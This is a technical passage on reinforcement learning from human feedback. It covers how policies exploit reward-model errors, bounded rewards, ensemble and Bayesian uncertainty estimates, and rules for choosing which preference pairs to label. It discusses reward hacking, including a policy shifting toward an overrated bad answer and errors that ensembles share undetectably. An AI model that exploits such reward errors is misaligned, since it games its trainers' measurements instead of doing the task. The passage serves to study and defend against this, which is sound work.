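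In the three-answer example, with the plain answer as the reference response, PAR turns the scores 1, 2 and 4 into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. At β = 0.25, the bad answer's share falls from 96% to 0.5%. Part of this drop comes from the sigmoid's slope, which is at most 1/4 and so acts like multiplying β by at least four. Flattening the high scores also helps. At β = 0.1, PAR gives the good answer 50% and the bad one 5%, for a true reward of 1.46, which is higher than any β achieves with the raw scores. PAR still scores the bad answer highest, so that answer's share reaches 44% at β = 0.05.

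Bounded rewards also stabilise the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards make the critic harder to train, which leads to erratic policy updates.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a common algorithm that uses a critic, and had an AI judge compare the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. After one pass through the data, the length-controlled win rate was 0.1% with raw reward scores and 70.8% with PAR. Rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 gave 67.0%. Averaging the weights of five reward models, which is related to the ensemble methods used to guard against error, gave 60.7%.

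The comparison with raw scores overstates how much the sigmoid helped, because the KL penalty was very weak (0.005) and the raw-score policy had collapsed. Linear rescaling acts much like a stronger penalty and keeps the relative sizes of all the gaps, yet it came within four points of PAR. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

On a second dataset, PAR prevented or reduced collapse in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. It made little difference when the algorithm had no critic, or for Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse with raw scores. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps performance high for longer, so developers do not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

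Two of the authors also judged 200 comparisons between PAR-trained policies and the starting model. They preferred the trained policies 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's overall estimate but does not show how PAR compares with other methods, because PAR's were the only trained policies in the sample.

The sigmoid discards information about large differences. Responses that score 5 and 6 above the reference get rewards of 0.993 and 0.998, so training barely favours the better one. Very bad responses also become hard to tell apart. Suppose a policy's responses are 1 better than the reference 99% of the time and 100 worse the rest of the time. Its average reward is slightly below the reference's before the sigmoid, but 0.72 after it, compared with 0.50 for matching the reference. PAR would therefore favour this policy despite its occasional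 very bad responses.

### Which errors are worth correcting

The approximation Var(e)/(2β) suggests labelling the responses that the trained policy will produce. If every rating is equally noisy and the reward model scores each response separately, the expected loss is smallest when each response gets ratings in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its probability under the policy. Liu derives a rule of the same form, and uniform sampling can need up to K times as many samples as that rule, where K is the number of options to be estimated.

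In the three-answer example, applying this rule to the best policy for β = 0.25 splits almost all the ratings equally between the good answer and the plain one, and leaves 0.2% for the bad one. This would be a poor way to begin, because the reward model's large error is on the bad answer. The rule assumes that every error is already small compared with β. Until they are, labels are also needed on responses that score highly enough for further training to make them more likely, however rare they are now.

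Such checks can require only a few labels. The reward model predicts that people will prefer the bad answer to the plain one 95% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. Of ten labels on that pair, about three would favour the bad answer instead of the predicted nine or ten, which is enough to expose the error.

However, a labeller has to see the bad answer. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the pool of candidates lacks a feature that the best policy relies on, no choice of labels from that pool can reveal the feature's value. Sampling from the policy as it trains can add responses that the reward model currently scores highly, including ones it overrates.

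## Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

In the three-answer example, the reward model gives the bad answer a score of 4, and the score alone gives no indication that it might be wrong. To aim labels at such errors, developers need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The predicted preference probability is not a reliable estimate, because a prediction of 50% can result either from too little evidence about which response is better or from strong evidence that people are evenly split.

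### Two reasons to predict 50%

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Suppose two ensembles, each with ten models, score the same pair of responses. In the first ensemble, every model predicts a 0.5 probability that people prefer the first response. In the second, five models predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but the label's variance comes entirely from the predicted randomness of the label in the first ensemble and partly from disagreement between the models in the second.

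| | All members at 0.5 | Members split between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the label | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the members' predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average variance within each member's prediction | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The second row measures epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would remove, and the third measures randomness in the labels, which would remain however many people answered. Suppose a labeller picks the first response, and we reweight each ensemble member by how well it predicted that choice. The second ensemble's average prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82, while the first ensemble's does not change.

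*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the distinction with a coin. After one head and one tail, someone who started with no opinion about the coin's bias should still be very unsure of it, with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, but the chance of heads on the next flip is 50% in both cases.

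Some reward models output a variance alongside each score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from ETH Zurich, classifies this variance as randomness in the reward itself rather than ignorance of it. The variance flattens the sigmoid towards 0.5, so a high value does not imply that more labels would help.

### Uncertainty about the gap

Labels never determine the absolute level of the rewards, so the members of an ensemble can settle on different levels. Suppose three members score a pair of responses at 5 and 4, −3 and −4, and 12 and 11. The standard deviation of each response's score is 7.5, yet all three members agree that the gap is 1. The variance of a gap is

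Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2·Cov(r₁, r₂),

and the covariance term removes whatever error the two responses share. *RewardUQ* handles the problem by adding a penalty that centres each member's rewards near zero, a step that its authors say developers often overlook.

However, *RewardUQ* builds its range for the gap between two responses' scores by subtracting the lowest plausible score of one from the highest plausible score of the other. This ignores the covariance between the scores, so the range is never narrower than the correct one and can be much wider. Calculating the uncertainty of the gap directly avoids this problem.

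The sigmoid shrinks this uncertainty just as it shrinks reward errors, by a factor of about σ′(Δ) when the uncertainty is small.

| Estimated gap | Range of preference probability | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 0.1 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 5 |
| 0 ± 1 | 27% to 73% | 46 |
| 4 ± 1 | 95.3% to 99.3% | 4 |
| 6 ± 1 | 99.3% to 99.9% | 0.6 |
| 6 ± 3 | 95.3% to 99.99% | 5 |

An uncertainty of 3 in a reward gap of 6 produces no more uncertainty in the preference probability than an uncertainty of 0.1 at a tie. An ensemble whose members disagree widely about rewards can therefore seem almost unanimous if developers compare only its predicted probabilities. Those probabilities correctly indicate that another label on the same pair would add little information, but the policy is trained on the rewards.

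### Confidence widths from fixed features

The cheapest estimator follows from the Fisher information of a linear reward model.

1. A language model with frozen weights turns each response into a list of features.
2. Developers fit the reward weights w to the labels, with a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² that keeps them small.
3. They add up the information in all the labelled pairs, H = λI + Σ σ′(Δᵢ)·zᵢzᵢᵀ, where zᵢ is the feature difference in pair i and I is the identity matrix.
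4. For a new pair with feature difference z, the standard deviation of the gap is about √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

This is a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true spread of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred on the best fit.

Suppose λ is 1 and the data consist of 100 near-ties whose responses differ by 1 in accuracy and in nothing else. The information about accuracy is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, so the width for another such pair is 1/√26, or 0.20. A pair that differs by 1 only in tone has a width of 1, because none of the labelled pairs differ in tone. If the 100 pairs had reward gaps of 6 instead, the information about accuracy would be only 1.25 and the width 0.90.

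*RewardUQ* leaves out the σ′ weights, as some earlier work does. The weights change whenever the reward estimate changes, so keeping them means recalculating the whole sum after each update. Without them, the width for accuracy in the example is 0.10 whether the labelled pairs were near-ties or had gaps of 6. Widening every estimate by a common factor cannot restore the difference between these two cases.

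With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries. Once developers have inverted H, a prediction takes roughly that many multiplications, which is little computation compared with running the language model.

The main weakness of the width is that it covers uncertainty about the weights but not the features. It is zero for two code solutions with identical features, even if only one works. Contradictory labels do not directly increase the width either, since the formula uses only the features and the estimated gaps.

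### Bootstrap ensembles

An ensemble can capture some uncertainty about the features, because training can adjust each member's whole network. Developers copy a model several times, give each copy a new random output layer and a different random resampling of the labels, and train the copies separately. The spread of the members' gaps estimates the uncertainty.

Training and storing several large models is expensive, so most ensembles are small. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of about 71%. The paper gives this error as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, so reducing it to 20% takes 51 members. Noise in the estimate could easily change which of two pairs looks more uncertain.

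Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of the model. Some train several small output networks on the same frozen features, and others train several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network and treats the resulting predictions as an ensemble. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the entire dataset does not change the spread of these predictions if the dropout rate is fixed. The spread therefore does not show whether a preference is supported by ten labels or by a thousand in the same proportions.

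*RewardUQ* trained four of these estimators on three preference datasets and compared them on RewardBench. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Confidence widths did best in most settings, but an ensemble of output networks did better when UltraFeedback was the training data.

The starting model mattered more. Both estimators with frozen features did much better when they started from a model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which train more of the network. This fits the weakness of fixed features, but it means that developers need a good reward model to begin with if they want these estimators to work well.

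The predicted probability ranges in *RewardUQ* also appear well calibrated, with errors below 0.01. This calibration error penalises only ranges that miss the observed frequency, so a range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The study did not test whether any estimator could be used to choose better pairs to label.

### Fixed random prior networks

Resampling cannot create disagreement that the data do not contain. If every label favours the longer response, every label in each resampled dataset will too, and all the ensemble members may learn the same rule and extend it to responses unlike any in the data. Osband and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an ensemble that has seen only zero rewards may predict zero everywhere.

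Their remedy pairs each member's trainable network with a fixed one that has random weights, and the member's prediction is the sum of the two outputs. Suppose the labels imply a gap of 2 on some pair, and the fixed networks of two members give 1 and −3. The trainable networks learn to contribute 1 and 5, so both totals are 2. On a very different pair, the fixed networks might give 4 and −2. If the trainable networks add nothing there, the members disagree by 6, which correctly reflects the fact that no labels constrain the prediction.

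This procedure is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise in the data, where each member trained on suitably perturbed data is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior. For reward models it is an approximation, because deep networks are not linear and preference labels modelled with a sigmoid do not have Gaussian noise.

*RewardUQ* uses a related method in its ensembles, a penalty that pulls each member's weights back towards their random starting values. Osband and colleagues compared this kind of penalty with adding a fixed network in reinforcement learning, and the fixed network worked significantly better. Adding it takes modest extra computation. The epistemic neural network, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), takes even less because it attaches one small network with a fixed random part to a single model.

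The uncertainty estimate depends on the kind of random network developers choose. In a synthetic test in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), standard random networks produced almost no uncertainty between clusters of training data, while a prior built from random waves produced uncertainty that grew with distance from the data. Nobody knows in advance which measure of distance suits the differences between two texts.

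### Filtering in a small subspace

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that avoids training several models by tracking uncertainty in only a few directions.

1. It trains one reward network on eight labelled comparisons and saves the weights at 200 points along the way.
2. It finds the 200 main directions in which the weights moved, and from then on allows changes only in those directions.
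3. It represents its belief about the 200 coordinates as a Gaussian with a mean and a covariance matrix.
4. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter updates both. This classic tracking algorithm treats the predicted probability as a straight line near the current estimate.
5. To measure uncertainty about a pair, it draws 100 reward networks from the Gaussian and compares their predictions.

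The slope of the straight line in step 4 is σ′(Δ) times the gradient of the reward gap, so one-sided comparisons barely change the belief. The filter assumes equal label noise at every gap, which makes the information in a label depend on the square of σ′(Δ). A comparison at a gap of 4 then counts about 1/200 as much as a near-tie, compared with 1/14 under the Fisher formula. A label that contradicts a confident prediction also has little effect, although it would cause a large update under the ordinary loss. The filter could therefore be slow to correct a confident mistake.

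Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with artificial labels and a budget of 60 comparisons. A run took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780 for a method that draws long chains of samples for the last layer. The method was about five times faster than an ensemble of five. Much of the speedup came from using only the newest label at each step, whereas the other methods retrained on all the labels.

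PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences better than the ensemble and about as well as the last-layer sampler. PreferenceEKF and the sampler also had the lowest calibration error. But selecting informative comparisons instead of random ones improved PreferenceEKF's learning score by only 0.01 (p = 0.077), while the ensemble's improved by 0.12. So most of PreferenceEKF's lead over the ensemble came from how it learned from labels rather than from which comparisons were selected. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed similarly, and no method gained from active selection when the labels came from crowd workers.

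The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The authors say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models. A subspace found from eight labels may also miss important directions, and the method assigns no uncertainty to directions outside the subspace.

### When ensemble members agree on the wrong answer

In an early test on language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label made the reward model no more accurate after 4,096 labels than choosing at random. The models predicted which of two summaries people preferred. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with 417 million parameters, had its own random output layer, and trained on a random half of the labels. From every 16 comparisons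 drawn at random, the researchers labelled the one on which the members' predictions varied most.

Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% did not help either. Gleave and Irving suspect that the randomness of people's choices varied so much from pair to pair that it hid the epistemic uncertainty.

To find out whether the ensemble's uncertainty was at fault, they needed to know the true preference probabilities. They trained a reward model on the full human dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained new ensembles on part of this data. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. The original ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good overall calibration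 does not show that a model's uncertainty estimates can identify its mistakes.

The correlation of 0.36 is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect estimator would achieve. Uncertainty predicts the typical size of an error, but the error on any one pair is partly random. If all pairs were equally uncertain, even a perfect estimator would have a correlation of zero. Still, the weak correlation and the failure of active selection both suggest that the uncertainty estimates are poor.

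Gleave and Irving's explanation is that all the members came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets each member learn from few labels, but it also keeps the members similar. They suggest training several separate language models instead. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* gives this some support, finding that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could score a trained policy's responses very differently, and that the pretraining seed strongly influenced the final policies.

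Separate pretraining would not remove every shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's error on a response as c + u, where c is common to all J models and u is specific to one. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2 have a disagreement of 0.16, and the error variance of their average is 1.04. Five models with no shared error and Var(u) = 2 disagree ten times as much, but the error variance of their average is only 0.4.

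The scores from an ensemble of reward models cannot, on their own, reveal an error that all the models share. For example, if all the models learned from labels that favour long answers, they can agree perfectly while overrating length. Each score is the response's true quality plus the model's error, so adding some quantity to every response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error would leave all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as careful human labels or an automatic check of the answer.

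In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.8. These figures are rough because errors were measured against another learned judge. The judge's noise looks like an error shared by all four models, which pushes the figures down, while any mistakes the judge shares with the models go undetected, which pushes them up.

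On a set of maths problems, averaging the scores of five models still selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

Developers can also use an uncertainty estimate without collecting any new labels, by making the rewards pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for how far to lower an uncertain reward. If the plausible rewards for a response follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the policy should train on

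μ − s²/(2β),

where the KL penalty's β also sets the degree of pessimism, a choice they make for simplicity. Their more general formula approaches the ensemble's average when β is large and its lowest score when β is small, so it connects two rules that developers already use.

In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, suppose the bad answer's score of 4 has a standard deviation of 1 and the other two scores are certain. The formula lowers the 4 to 2, and the bad answer's share of the policy falls from 96% to 0.9%. Developers would first have to remove each member's arbitrary offset for the prompt, or the penalty would partly reflect meaningless differences. If every member overrates the bad answer by the same amount, s is zero and the answer's share stays at 96%.

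## Rules for choosing which pairs to label

Suppose developers have a fixed pool of unlabelled pairs and can label only a few. For each pair, the reward model estimates the reward gap, and an ensemble or a formula gives the estimate's standard deviation. An acquisition rule turns these numbers into a score, and the developers label the pairs that score highest.

The rules can disagree completely. For example, four pairs might have estimated gaps of 0 ± 0.2, 0.5 ± 1, 3 ± 1.5 and 8 ± 3, with standard deviations after the ± signs. For the first pair, earlier labels already show that people are about evenly split. In the last pair, one response is almost certainly better, but its lead could be anywhere from 2 to 14. Some rules rank the first pair highest and the last pair lowest, while others do the reverse.

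### Scores for a single pair

A common rule picks the pair with the highest predictive entropy,

−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p),

where p = σ(Δ) is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so this amounts to labelling the pair with the smallest estimated gap. In the example it picks 0 ± 0.2, which is a poor choice. The standard deviation does not enter the formula, so a pair that nobody has labelled can get the same score as one on which people really do disagree.

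The opposite rule picks the pair with the largest estimated reward gap. It helps when the reward model is confident and wrong, because a contradicting label then causes a large correction. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combine a measure of the preference model's certainty with the language model's predictive entropy. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, tested this method on Llama-2-7B, where it did well in the first round and badly later. They suggest that large predicted gaps are often wrong at first, but that most are correct once the reward estimates improve, so labelling those pairs adds little.

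A width rule picks the pair whose gap has the largest standard deviation, which is √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for a linear reward model with feature difference z and information matrix H. It favours pairs whose responses differ in ways the earlier labels did not cover. In the example it picks the pair with a gap of 8 ± 3, where a label is unlikely to add much information because only about one label in 86, averaged over the plausible gaps, would contradict the prediction.

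One rule picks the pairs with the highest variance in predicted probability, Var(σ(Δ)), which depends on both the gap Δ and its uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used this rule, as did Gleave and Irving. When the gap's standard deviation s is small, the variance is about σ′(Δ)²·s², so it falls quickly as the gap grows. For example, the rule picks a pair with a gap of 0.5 ± 1 (variance 0.041) over one with a gap of 3 ± 1.5 (variance 0.016).

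Expected information gain measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. With H now standing for entropy, it equals

H(average p) − average of H(p),

where both averages run over the plausible reward models. The first term is large when the label is hard to predict. The second is small when each plausible model predicts the label confidently. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, describes the ideal as a comparison where the model is uncertain but a human can answer clearly. On a well-measured near-tie, both terms are close to 1 bit and cancel.

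Information gain is also highest for the 0.5 ± 1 pair, at 0.13 bits, but the 3 ± 1.5 pair is close behind at 0.10. When the uncertainty is modest, the gain in nats is roughly Var(p)/(2p(1 − p)), so the same variance in p yields a larger gain when one response is strongly favoured. The rule needs a good uncertainty estimate. It also counts information about every parameter, including those that hardly affect the policy.

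### Origins in robotics

Roboticists used such rules before language-model developers did. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learned the weights of a driving reward from people's comparisons of trajectories. Each answer rules out the weights that would have implied the opposite choice. They chose each question to maximise the volume of plausible weights it was guaranteed to remove, whichever answer was given. Bıyık and Sadigh extended the rule to batches of questions in 2018. According to Stanford's materials, a simulated car drove erratically before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

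When answers are noisy, volume removal gives the best possible score to comparing a trajectory with itself. A noisy answer makes some weights less plausible without ruling them out, and the score becomes the smaller of the two average choice probabilities. That score is highest when both probabilities are 1/2, as they are when the two trajectories are identical. Information gain avoids this problem because the answer to such a question provides exactly 0 bits.

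### D-optimal and G-optimal design

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, judges a whole set of labels by the Fisher information matrix they would produce. The contribution of each pair is σ′(Δ)·zzᵀ. D-optimal design chooses the set that maximises the determinant of the total, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Stanford's materials give a simple formula for adding one pair at a time. A label raises the logarithm of the determinant by

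log(1 + σ′(Δ)·s²).

This gain is large only when both the size of the gap and the winner are uncertain, and in the example the rule picks the pair with a gap of 0.5 ± 1. If uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, half the gain approximates the expected information gain. The approximation is good at 0.5 ± 1, but at 8 ± 3 it is only a twentieth of the true value, because it uses the slope at the estimated gap of 8 and ignores the chance that the real gap is much smaller, which would make a label more informative.

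To save computation, many methods leave out the σ′ weight, so the score becomes log(1 + s²) and the rule chooses 8 ± 3. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the resulting design is not guaranteed to be optimal. However, the weight depends on the current estimate of the gap, which can be wrong. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scores the bad answer 3 points above the plain one, although it is 1 point worse. At an estimated gap of 3, the weight is less than a fifth of its value at a tie, so a weighted rule tends to avoid a comparison that would expose the error.

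G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance, zᵀH⁻¹z, over all pairs in the pool. A greedy version labels whichever pair currently has the largest variance, so it is a width rule. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, without the σ′ weight, D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same when developers can split labels among pairs in any proportion.

D-optimal and G-optimal design can allocate labels very differently when each pair is weighted by the slope σ′(Δ). Suppose the pairs share no features, so a label on one gives no information about another. With plenty of labels, D-optimal design splits them equally between the pairs, because the slopes only add a constant to the logarithm of the determinant. G-optimal design has to equalise the variances, so it gives each pair labels in proportion to 1/σ′(Δ). A pair with a gap of 8 then gets about 750 times as many labels as a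 tied pair.

The table gives each pair's score under each rule, assuming the four pairs share no features. The entropy row uses the probability at the estimated gap. The G-optimal rows give the largest variance left in the pool after one label, so lower is better.

| Rule | 0 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 1 | 3 ± 1.5 | 8 ± 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.004 | 0 ± 0.2 |
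| Largest estimated gap | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 8 ± 3 |
| Confidence width | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 8 ± 3 |
| Variance of probability | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.5 ± 1 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.5 ± 1 |
| D-optimal, with σ′ | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.097 | 0.003 | 0.5 ± 1 |
| D-optimal, without σ′ | 0.04 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 2.30 | 8 ± 3 |
| G-optimal, with σ′ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.97 | 8 ± 3 |
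| G-optimal, without σ′ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.25 | 8 ± 3 |

In the G-optimal rows, the choice is the same with or without the weight, but the estimated benefit of the label is very different. Leaving out the weight makes a single label on 8 ± 3 appear to cut the largest variance in the pool from 9 to 2.25, when it would realistically fall only to 8.97.

### Why uniform sampling of prompts can fail

Random labelling covers common kinds of prompt well but may miss rare ones. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with N prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model with two features. Subtracting the worse response's features from the better one's gives (1, 0) for every prompt except one, for which it gives (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is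 higher by α/2 on every prompt.

If developers label T prompts at random and T is much smaller than N, they will probably miss the odd prompt. All T labels will probably favour the better response, because Das and colleagues set α to 2·log(N − 1), which gives each label only a 1-in-N chance of favouring the worse one. The best-fitting weights of length at most α are then (α, 0). These weights order the ordinary prompts correctly but predict a gap of −α/2 on the odd prompt, so the policy picks the worse response to it. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the policy makes this mistake at least 98% of the time and loses 9.2 units of reward on that prompt.

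A width rule, which selects the pair with the widest interval, avoids the mistake. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the widest interval in the pool, so it comes next.

The failure looks serious because the theorem concerns a policy's loss on its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.0009, so uniform sampling is nearly harmless in this example unless the rare prompt has unusually high stakes, as a question about a drug overdose might.

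Das and colleagues' algorithm, APO, repeatedly labels the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, using the σ′ weight to measure uncertainty. Its worst-prompt loss after T labels is at most of order d·√(κ/T), up to logarithms and factors for the size of the weights, where d is the number of features and κ is the largest value of 1/σ′. They believe the factor √κ is unavoidable because they measure the loss in reward rather than in preference probability. In the published version, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound of order d/√T.

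The version of APO tested on language models drops the σ′ weight. In two tasks, its policies beat those trained on randomly chosen pairs by about 60 to 40, although one task used a pool weighted towards near-ties to make selection matter more.

### Ordering every pair correctly

Zhao and Jun instead aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool, with high probability. For this goal, the location of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. If the interval for a gap runs from 2 to 10, the order is settled despite the large uncertainty, whereas an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 leaves the order open because it includes zero.

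Their greedy rule therefore scores each pair by its remaining uncertainty,

confidence width − |estimated gap|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The score is the amount by which the width has to shrink before the interval excludes zero. It is negative once the order is settled, and the rule then leaves that pair alone as long as any order is still open.

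If the width is two standard deviations, the four pairs score 0.4, 1.5, 0 and −2, so the rule picks 0.5 ± 1. With more cautious intervals, wider than 3.75 standard deviations, 8 ± 3 scores highest. The confidence bound in Zhao and Jun's theory uses about 5.6 standard deviations for a pool of four pairs and a 5% chance of failure, so at that width the rule makes the same choice as a rule based on width alone.

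They show the benefit of the greedy rule on a pool of d pairs that share no features. All the gaps are 1 except for one near-tie, which has a small gap ε. A width rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the near-tie needs, for a total of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair once its order is clear, so the total falls to order d + 1/ε². With 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,100 labels instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

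The second algorithm chooses labels a whole round at a time. In each round, it divides the labels among pairs to minimise the largest ratio of gap variance to squared gap, then drops the pairs whose order is settled. At the end, it collects new labels for all the selected pairs and fits the reward model to them, because the confidence bound assumes that the choice of pairs did not depend on earlier labels.

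The algorithm has an upper bound on the number of labels it needs, and Zhao and Jun compare the bound's main term with a lower bound that applies to any method. If no true gap exceeds B, the main term is at most 1/(8σ′(B)) times the lower bound. This factor is about 1.2 for B = 2, 7 for B = 4 and 370 for B = 8.

The guarantee weakens at large gaps because the confidence interval measures the gap's size, which takes far more labels than determining its sign. For a pool of one pair with a gap of 8, the main term is about 32 times the lower bound.

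The theory also requires a long warm-up. With 100 pairs, 15 features, gaps of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula needs more than six million labels before the main rounds begin. Zhao and Jun tested a practical version on a pool of this size, using 75 warm-up labels.

### What the experiments found

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They trained only a linear reward on fixed features from a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random labelling and four active rules. D-optimal design did well early and then slowed, while choosing the smallest estimated gap started slowly but nearly caught up. The greedy rule combines the strengths of both because its score contains a width and an estimated gap.

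They say D-optimal design slows down because it doesn't use the labels it collects. This doesn't quite fit their formula for the design, which includes the slope at the estimated gap and so depends on the labels.

Next, they used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models rated the chosen responses. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives on both models' ratings at three labelling budgets, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

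A separate test of the round-based algorithm used artificial data, with sixty pairs whose gaps were between 0.61 and 1 and forty whose gaps were below 0.1. Apart from the direction of the true weights, the forty near-ties all varied along one shared feature direction, while each of the other pairs varied along its own random direction. Choosing the smallest estimated gap did worst because it used its labels on the near-ties, which gave little information about the other directions. The round-based algorithm did best at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

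The score in this test was the share of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its confidence width, which is close to what the algorithm is designed to increase. A method can order a pair correctly without meeting that condition. The budgets also amount to at least 100 labels per pair, whereas most preference datasets have only one.

### Whether every ordering matters

Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should describe the relative quality of all responses, so they object to judging it only by the best response it finds. A model might pick the best of three responses and still confuse the other two.

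The harm from such confusion depends on how the scores affect the policy. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true rewards are 7, 1 and 0, and β is 1. Swapping the scores of the two poor responses lowers the policy's average true reward by only 0.0016, because the policy almost never produces either. If the rewards are 7, 6 and 0, swapping the scores of the two good responses lowers it by 0.46. The second loss is about 300 times the first, although both mistakes reverse a pair whose true rewards differ by 1.

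The d/ε² example has a similar problem. Nearly all of the saving comes from not labelling every pair as many times as a single near-tie requires. If developers accepted a possible mistake on that near-tie, they would lose at most ε of reward on it and would need only about d labels under either rule.

Correct orderings are not sufficient either, because the policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

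Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, aim at the policy directly. They choose labels to minimise

½ · trace(G·I⁻¹),

where I is the information about the reward weights and G is the covariance of the features across the policy's own responses, divided by the KL penalty β. The expression estimates the average loss in the penalised objective, and it is the expected value of the earlier approximation Var(e)/(2β). If the reward model scores each response separately, an error on a response with probability p gets a weight of p(1 − p)/β. A response that the policy gives half the time then counts about 25 times as much as one it gives 1% of the time.

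This criterion ignores orderings that have little effect on the policy. But developers must calculate G from the current reward estimate, so the criterion can also miss an overrated response that the policy rarely gives now.

Du and colleagues' method had 29.1% lower regret than the same method without its correction for biased AI judges, on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Regret here is relative to an estimated target reward. Both versions used the same policy weighting, so the figure does not measure how much the weighting helps. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

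### A benchmark of eight methods

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data, using features from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The methods included entropy, the largest estimated gap, D-optimal design with and without the σ′ weight, and BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch. Existing reward models supplied the labels. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, gave each method 20,000 candidate pairs to choose from, and retrained a small neural network on all the labels collected so far.

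They judged the resulting reward models by how well each model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and by the quality of its top-ranked response. Two versions of weighted D-optimal design, one of which also counts the information from earlier rounds, gave the best and most stable results. Both outperformed the unweighted version, among other methods, which suggests that including the slope is worthwhile even though developers have to estimate it.

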